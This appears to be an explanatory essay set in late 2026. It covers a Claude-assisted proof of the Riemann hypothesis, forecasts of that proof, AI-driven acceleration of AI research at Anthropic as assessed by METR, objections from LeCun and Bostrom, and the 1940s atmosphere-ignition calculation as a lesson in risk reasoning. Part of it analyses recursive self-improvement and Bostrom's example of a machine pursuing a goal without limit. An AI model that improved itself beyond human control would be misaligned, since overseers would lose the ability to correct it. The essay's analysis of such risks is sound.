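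Rubinstein has also written an explanation, with help from three AI systems. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the explanation divides the argument into 15 steps and connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians usually study for other reasons. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. This is useful because, for example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ must be either 0 or at least 1,048,576 in size, so proving that it is smaller than that proves that it is 0.

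His draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and was incomplete. Others have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, largely with AI, and no independent reviewer has read either in full. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that on 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which sets out the core of the argument. Axiom, a company that works on AI for mathematics, says it has extended the method to other functions. Axiom's version relies on three outside assumptions, and nobody has yet confirmed that they match the published theorems they come from.

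The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its rules require that a proof be published in a suitable outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept the proof, so the institute could not pay before late 2028. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

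There may also be a second proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. The draft is more than 900 pages long and takes a completely different approach. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints a newspaper report in which Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, calls the draft credible and without major gaps. Masullo said it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". The draft has no Lean version, so nobody can check it in a day.

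If Masullo's proof is correct, an unaided person could prove the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude's proof would then be evidence mainly of greater speed, since they took about six weeks and Masullo took twelve years.

### What forecasters had expected

Very few people thought a proof would come in 2026. These forecasts come from Understanding AI and the blog thezvi:

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
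|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | July 2026 | a proof in the 2040s |
| Terence Tao | 35 days before the proof | "maybe 2050" |
| Metaculus | about a week before | a proof in 2035 |
| Superforecasters, for the Forecasting Research Institute | before the proof | 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026 |

Claude did worse than any of them, putting the chance of a proof of this kind within 40 days at 0.05 percent.

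Some of these forecasts were worse than others. Superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records on past questions, gave what happened a 10 percent chance, one fifth of the probability assigned by someone who had said 50 percent. That is a poor result, but events they give a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so one such result doesn't show that their method is bad. The Metaculus date was far in the future, but as thezvi notes, many people there don't update their predictions, so they probably expected it somewhat earlier than 2035.

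Tao's forecast is more informative because he gave a reason. He thought the problem needed something beyond current AI. Alpöge used an unreleased internal version of Claude, so Tao may have been right about the systems he knew. If so, he underestimated how quickly companies would improve on them.

Some predictions were more accurate. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200. In July 2026 a writer called Myk posted a mock history of the future that dated the proof to 21 November, one day after the real announcement. The same post had Gödel's theorem overturned the following February, so the close match was probably luck.

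Predictions about AI have also often been too optimistic, as when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer chess champion thirty years too early. The Riemann forecasts are evidence that even well-informed people were underestimating AI in mathematics in 2026, but they are weak evidence about other fields. Forecasters can also overcorrect. After the proof, traders on a prediction market raised the estimated chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5 percent to over 50 percent. Thezvi, whose author had expected rapid progress, called that an overreaction.

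### Yudkowsky's uranium comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the announcement was like a private company saying it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. He conceded that this is below weapons grade, which is about 90 percent uranium-235, but he worried that the same production line might soon produce something deadly.

Enrichment to 15 percent would be alarming because a plant that has reached that level has already removed about 96 percent of the uranium-238 it must remove to make material for a bomb, and it can remove the rest by the same process. Natural uranium contains about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 15 percent enrichment there are fewer than six, and at 90 percent there is only one for every nine atoms of uranium-235.

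People disagree about whether AI is in a similar position. An engineer at an enrichment plant can measure how enriched the uranium is and knows that the process works all the way to 90%. Nobody can measure how close a proof of the Riemann hypothesis brings AI to superintelligence, or knows whether the methods behind the proof will go the rest of the way. Yudkowsky thinks those methods will make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI.

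Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, has also used a nuclear comparison and claims that superintelligence is arriving. Yann LeCun replied to him with the example of driving, which most adults learn and which involves no proofs.

Yudkowsky also stresses that people had named this problem in advance. Because they had singled it out years before as a warning sign, a sceptic could less easily argue that AI was merely solving famous problems that happened to be easy for machines, as one could after earlier results. In December 2024 Yudkowsky told his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way already. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also used the problem in 2014, in a story about a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware to find a proof. But Bostrom was warning about machines that pursue a goal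 without limit, and did not propose the proof as a measure of a machine's capability.

The proof also avoids the main weakness of the ARC-AGI results, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to put in the training data. Masullo had shown his draft to other mathematicians, but he kept it away from AI systems, and it takes a different approach from the proof.

### The mathematician's part in it

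Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge had planned since he was a student to work on the hypothesis, and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful. Someone without that training could hardly have recognised Stepanov's method in one of OpenAI's arguments.

Claude's two attempts give some support to the view that the steering mattered. Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in the summer and failed, then succeeded in the autumn with Alpöge directing it. But the comparison is imperfect, because the later version of Claude may have been more capable, and OpenAI's argument did not appear until October, after the first attempt.

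Alpöge's part does not fully explain the proof either. Outstanding number theorists had been available for 167 years, and by his own account he could not have done the technical work that finished it. The most natural conclusion is that an expert with Claude can now do something that neither could do alone, at least not in six weeks. This is the kind of intelligence amplifier that Ashby hoped for in 1956, but it falls short of a machine that is more capable than people without their help. A proof of similar difficulty would be much better evidence of such a machine if the system's users had chosen only the problem.

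If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude, not Alpöge, suggested the length of the chain, and the suggestion was original and surprised an expert. That is hard to reconcile with the old view that a machine can only do what people already know how to order it to do. In February, Chen and his colleagues did not claim that language models had made revolutionary discoveries, their highest tier of evidence for general intelligence. The Riemann proof has a good claim to be such a discovery, though Alpöge would share the credit.

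### Why mathematics may be a special case

A checker can identify which steps of a proof fail, so Claude can try again as often as its computing resources allow. Developers can also train a model on the attempts that succeed, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of games against itself. Most work provides no such feedback. Understanding AI suggests that AI systems might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

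Yudkowsky replies that machines need to excel only at things people can test, if AI research is one of them. But testing a new training method means running it, which takes time and money, and a model that scores higher may not be better at what people want from it. AI research is therefore easier to check than diplomacy but harder to check than a proof.

Suppose someone is choosing between three views of AI, each of which implies a different chance of a proof in 2026. The percentages are invented.

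| View | Chance of a proof in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI progress is nearly over | 1% |
| AI will surpass people only where computers can check the answers | 20% |
| AI will soon surpass people at almost everything | 30% |

The proof multiplies the odds of the third view against the first by 30, but the odds of the third against the second by only 1.5. Someone who thought in October that AI progress had stalled should therefore have changed their mind a great deal, while someone who was unsure whether mathematical skill would carry over to other work should still be about as unsure as before. People who had already adjusted their views after the results of May and September needed to adjust them less in November.

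### A proof that nobody yet understands

Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, was excited that someone had solved the problem but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics has protested against presenting such work as an advance for the discipline.

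HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* describes interviews with mathematicians, all recorded before the announcement, about how they would feel if an AI produced a proof of the hypothesis that had been checked but that nobody could follow. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin said he would not regard it as a proof for himself. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thought it would still be a great achievement, because researchers could study it piece by piece.

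This is a serious complaint in mathematics, because mathematicians want proofs partly for the ideas in them. But it does little to show that machines cannot surpass people, because a machine that found correct and important arguments beyond human understanding would be more capable than people in at least one respect.

But the length of Alpöge's code is not evidence of such depth, because Sernau's team removed more than 99 percent of it within five days. The relevant ratio is the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one (Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody can calculate it for this proof until someone finishes the human version.

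Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said in his interview that people might not understand a proof because it is badly explained or because it is too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime. Rubinstein's 15 steps and Holtz's six pages suggest that bad explanation has been the main obstacle to understanding Alpöge's proof. If mathematicians can follow it within a year or two, Claude will have helped to find an argument that people had missed but could understand, as a very good human colleague might have done.

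## AI research, paid work and driving

People designed the version of Claude that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. If machines became better than people at that design work, people might need to design only the first in a series of increasingly capable minds. AI already seems to speed up AI research a good deal, at least at Anthropic, though people still direct the research. But no car can drive itself everywhere a teenager could drive it, which critics take as a sign that machine ability is much narrower than it looks.

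### Good's argument and its threshold

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

The first step follows from his definition, but "unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. His argument also requires less than he assumed, since a machine that was better than people only at AI research could start the process, and one that merely helped researchers might start it slowly.

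Whether the process then speeds up or dies away depends on how strongly each improvement affects the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 percent. The outcome depends on the product of the elasticities around the loop.

As an invented example, suppose a model 10 percent better than expected lets its makers do 8 percent more research, which is an elasticity of 0.8. If that extra research makes the next model 4 percent better than it would have been, the second elasticity is 0.5 and the product of the two is 0.4. If it makes the next model 12 percent better, the second elasticity is 1.5 and the product is 1.2.

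| Round | Extra improvement, product 0.4 | Extra improvement, product 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4% | 12% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 14.4% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 10 | about 0.001% | 62% |

The threshold is 1, as it was for k in a reactor. Unlike k, which stayed about the same from one generation to the next, the product for AI may change.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two complications. The first is delay, because an improvement speeds up research only after engineers have tested it, trained a model with it and deployed that model. With a product of 1.2, gains double about every four rounds, which takes four months if a round lasts a month and four years if it lasts a year. The second is that progress gets harder as capability rises, so a real acceleration can stop without anyone intervening. For example, if the product starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each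 round, the gains are 10, 12, 13.2, 13.2, 11.9 and 9.5 percent.

### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale that Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without human involvement. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

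By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 (close collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledges that its own models did the rating.

Anthropic gave newer figures when it prepared to sell shares. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post scornful of the company, that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is a reason to believe such figures. But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress.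 Anthropic's staff cut the code for the Riemann proof by more than 99 percent, and it still proves the same theorem.

These are all Anthropic's reports about itself, and they describe how much work Claude does, not how much faster the research goes. If people still choose the experiments and wait for the results, Claude could do most of the work without speeding up the research much.

### METR's investigation

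METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied that second question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It had access to data on training and computing, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

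One piece of evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the computing used for training had not started to grow faster, so it ruled that out as the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, then by that estimate it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

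Anthropic staff gave much larger estimates in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

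Even if the staff were right, the company would not be working 12 times as fast. Suppose Claude makes a researcher 12 times as fast at half of her work, and the other half, which includes waiting for training runs to finish, takes as long as before. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 + 50 ÷ 12, or about 54 hours. She is 1.85 times as fast overall, which is close to METR's estimate for the company.

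The philosopher Toby Ord reads the benchmark scores differently. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. If one allows for the jump, progress since then is only about 1.4 times as fast. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the public models could fit this kind of explanation, but that the unreleased ones continue along the steeper line. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that METR relied mainly on other evidence, and that the scores are just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish.

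The main weakness of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that outside readers have to take METR's word for its most important judgement. According to the evaluators, Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster, and he may well be right.

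The index also covers only tasks that are easy to grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. But an index can miss progress too. METR observed that AI's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster, even as AI began to solve famous problems.

### Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches that threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would have brought in two. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

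In its August risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached that threshold and put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

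On 10 November Anthropic told American regulators that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. This replaces the August finding, which was a figure for past progress based on data that METR could examine. The new determination rests on forecasts, and the company has not said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

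Neither claim means a machine has designed a better machine in Good's sense. Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is close to replacing its research staff. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future", as Tech Trenches reports.

The pace of progress can double without the feedback passing the threshold. Suppose more staff and chips would improve each model by 10 percent without any help from AI, and each improvement also adds half its own size to the next. The gains are then 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 percent, and they level off at 20. That is double the original pace, but the product is only 0.5, so the gains would fade if people stopped adding staff and chips.

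Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the real figure in September. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, but seemed to be getting stronger. METR's later finding is compatible with this. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion, and it could not rule out a much faster pace within six months. The evidence for an explosion would be stronger if the pace kept rising when the company added nothing but better AI.

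AI progress can also speed up for other reasons, and a single good idea can be enough to raise the rate for a while. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models such as o3.

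Some experts at a July 2025 workshop, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, saw AI-assisted research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Jon Crowcroft of Cambridge told Live Science that using tools to make better tools "is as old as the flint and iron age". This kind of feedback is old, but compilers, which translate programs into instructions a computer can run, don't suggest what to research next. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

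METR's report changed the minds of some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that a company will build superintelligence within a year. These are opinions, and most of the evidence that persuaded METR is still secret.

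### How long a task AI can finish

METR also tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, and compares their success with how long skilled people need for each task. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's January table, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. METR later made a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20 percent.

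A model with a horizon of 320 minutes fails half of the tasks that take people that long, so the figure doesn't show that it can be left alone for five hours. The estimates are also rough at the upper end. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, or about 12 hours.

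Newer models have gone past what the suite can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. This is strong evidence that models can do much longer programming tasks than they could two years ago. It doesn't show how much longer, and it is weak evidence about work that a program cannot grade.

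### Whole papers and paid jobs

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. The company made the measurements itself. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is aiming for a full AI researcher by March 2028.

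Kirgis and colleagues tried a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have judged them harshly because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the result fits descriptions by Anthropic and METR of AI doing much of the labour while people supply the direction and judgement.

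Other kinds of work can show whether skill at research carries over. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations and games. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, judges accepted the best system's work on 2.5 percent of projects, or about six. They accepted GPT-5's work on 1.7 percent, although it scored 57 percent under the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues published that month.

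Those scores are more than a year old, so they are poor evidence about the models of late 2026, though they are better evidence that a system can do well on exams and much worse at paid work. This is partly because a client wants the whole job done. If a project has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it completes about 1 percent of projects without a mistake. At 95 percent a step it completes 36 percent of them, and at 99 percent it completes 82 percent. Steady progress on individual steps can therefore look like no progress on whole projects for years, and then like a sudden leap.

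Companies' claims that AI has replaced workers deserve some suspicion. In The Week, Gary Marcus describes a "Klarna Effect", named after a Swedish payments company, in which employers boast that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly hire people again.

### The teenager and the driverless car

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, raised the best-known objection on 22 November, two days after the Riemann announcement, in reply to Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence was here. In a post that NDTV reproduces, LeCun wrote that we still lack "level-5 autonomous driving", even though companies have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

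One reply was that the teenager had 17 years of training before learning to drive. That is fair, since she already knew what a road is, how a ball bounces and what a child chasing it will do. But someone awake for 16 hours a day has had only about 99,000 hours of experience by the age of 17, and on LeCun's figures the machines have had at least ten thousand times as much. This comparison leaves out what evolution built into her brain.

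Another reply was that superhuman driverless cars are already carrying passengers. Much of the disagreement is about levels of automation. Robotaxis are level 4, which means they drive themselves with nobody ready to take over, but only in certain places or conditions. A level-5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The distance was too short to say much about deaths alone, since American drivers cause roughly one for every 80 million miles. Waymo has an interest in the result, but even if the true reduction was half as large, its cars were safer than human drivers on the streets they served.

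So LeCun is right that machines learn inefficiently, but as his critics say, a machine can still become very good at driving. Chollet drew this distinction between skill and intelligence. If "more capable" means able to do more, inefficient learning only makes machines more expensive to train when there is enough data. It limits what they can do when data are scarce, as with a rare disease or a new kind of war.

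### Whether physical skill belongs in the question

I. J. Good wrote of "intellectual activities", and most definitions of superintelligence mention only cognitive tasks. One could therefore reply to LeCun that driving and housework are irrelevant, just as losing the use of her hands doesn't make a physicist worse at physics.

Driving tests intelligence in a way that running a marathon doesn't. A car's computer can easily turn the wheel and press the brake. The difficult part is recognising what is happening and predicting what people will do next, which is cognitive by any ordinary meaning of the word.

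A simple way to tell whether a household robot is limited by its body or its software is to have a person operate it from another room, seeing only what its cameras see. If the person can fold the laundry with it and its own software can't, the limit is the software. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot called Neo, and it planned to have employees steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. This suggests that the robot's body was good enough, at least for those chores.

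Anil Seth told Live Science that AI is very good at tasks such as coding and mathematical proofs but much worse at common sense and at acting in the real world. This is strong evidence against Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived. It is weaker evidence against the claim that people can build it, because a system excellent at AI research might help find the methods that robots need. Whether it could depends partly on how much that research relies on slow trials with physical robots, which more thinking would not speed up.

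### Always the first day at work

Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI, but he also thinks it doesn't build up experience as it works, which nearly every job requires. The Week reports that he compares using it to working with a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

He means that these systems lack continual learning, because the numbers in a model's network stay fixed after training. A new accountant makes mistakes in her first month, but by her tenth she knows which clients send their receipts late and which of her manager's rules matter. A model can handle the same accounts for ten months without improving unless someone retrains it or gives it a record of what happened.

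Developers usually choose the record, which can help a great deal, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But notes preserve facts better than skills such as riding a bicycle, which people can't learn just by reading excellent notes.

The gap may matter less for Good's argument than for the accountant's employer. Anthropic trains a new model every few months, and its researchers can build what they learned from the last one into the next, so the company improves even though no single model does. This would be a poor substitute if each model had to learn a research project over several years, as a doctoral student does. A fair test would be to give an AI system an ordinary office job for six months, without retraining it, and compare how often its colleagues had to correct it in the first and last months.

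## The calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

If AI can help to build more capable AI, people have to decide whether to go ahead before anyone knows how the result will behave. Those for and against going ahead both cite the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 some of them wondered whether the first explosion might set fire to the air. They calculated that it would not, and they were right. People now disagree about who bore the burden of proof before the test.

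### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists in Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb could make hydrogen in the air and water fuse into helium. The fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, later became the main concern.

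Hans Bethe, who had explained how fusion powers the stars, immediately doubted that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He later recalled that he soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures, and that ignition was extremely unlikely without them. Teller then asked Emil Konopinski to calculate the problem more fully. In a 1991 interview that undefined314 quotes on Physics Forums, Bethe said Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

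By July 1945, when the project tested its first bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico, the idea had become a joke. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes Enrico Fermi taking bets on whether the test would wipe out life on Earth. But James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw a flash that lasted much longer than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

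The best-known calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, 13 months after the Trinity test, not six months before it as Hackaday states. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943 but never published it, so it is hard to say exactly how much they had shown before Trinity. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had extrapolated further from known facts. But Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to stress its safety.

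### Energy gained and energy lost

Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires an extremely high temperature. When two react, they release up to 17.7 million electron volts. The resulting fast particles can heat the surrounding air and cause more reactions.

Hot air also loses energy through radiation. The nuclei share their energy with electrons, which give off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them. This radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The reactions can spread only if they release energy faster than the radiation removes it.

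Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out, which is what the physicists wanted. The multiplication factor k in a reactor works the opposite way, with the chain reaction growing when k is above 1.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for instance, that nuclei always react if they come close enough to touch, and that every reaction releases the full 17.7 million electron volts. Even so, they found that the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The smallest safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, was about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees.

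No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. In a small fireball the fast particles would escape before heating anything, so the report considered a ball of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The physicists thought at most 1 percent would. The Nagasaki bomb had fissioned about one kilogram.

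A hydrogen bomb would waste less energy as radiation, so they added a second argument. In a large fireball, light would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off some of their energy too, which would quench the reaction as it grew. This is the reverse of an effect that Arthur Compton, who later ran the Chicago project, discovered in the 1920s.

The report ends less confidently than it begins. It says that some "less simple mode of burning" might still sustain itself, though it considers this a distant possibility. It also warns that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world with radioactivity. It calls further work "highly desirable" because its argument is complicated and lacks good experimental support.

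In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a runaway fusion reaction under any circumstances. They also calculated that a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans if they held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

### Compton's three in a million

Oppenheimer had taken Teller's worry to Compton in 1942. In his 1956 memoir, Compton recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He wrote that the physicists could not build the bomb unless they firmly concluded that it would not explode the air or the sea.

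The famous number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton. She wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later treated three in a million as the theorists' own estimate.

Buck's account is doubtful, because LA-602 contains no such probability. A safety factor of 1.6 means that the reaction dies out if the assumptions are right. Converting that factor into a probability would have required an estimate of how likely the assumptions were to be wrong, and no surviving calculation includes such an estimate. Bethe always maintained that there had been no real chance of ignition. Compton probably wanted a strong assurance before the test, but the figure may be only his way of explaining that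 to Buck seventeen years later.

A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is at least a reasonable size for a threshold. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so that chance equals an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

### A risk estimate is only as good as its argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. Suppose X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument has no serious flaw. Then:

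P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk that remains if the argument is flawed.

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that it is flawed. Even if it is flawed, she thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, and gives that one chance in a thousand as well:

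P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

Her estimate should be about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so calculating the first more precisely would barely change it.

Physicists have given much smaller figures than one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. No one has ever made an argument reliable enough to support a number that small.

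One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all checked papers as closely as the top journals do. An accelerator on Long Island operated for five years with a gap in its safety argument, which was that natural particles from space cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. The gap was that nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, the same selection effect that complicates arguments from evolution. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the gap, repaired the argument, and still found a very low risk.

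Doubt about the argument nearly always raises a risk estimate of one in a billion, because the true risk can't be much lower. With a calculated risk of 40 percent, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel.

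P(X | not A) is harder to estimate, and its value can determine whether the risk is acceptable. For ignition, P(X | A) is zero by the report's own conclusion. If there was one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, the total risk would meet Compton's supposed threshold only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, was below three in a thousand. One could defend a figure that low, because the flaw would have to be large and in the dangerous direction, and a bomb would still have to heat the air enough. But that is a judgement that cannot be derived from LA-602.

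The remedy for a possible flaw in one argument is a second argument that does not depend on it. Weaver and Wood's study and the quenching argument in LA-602 both help for this reason, because a flaw in one argument then leads to disaster only if the others fail too.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

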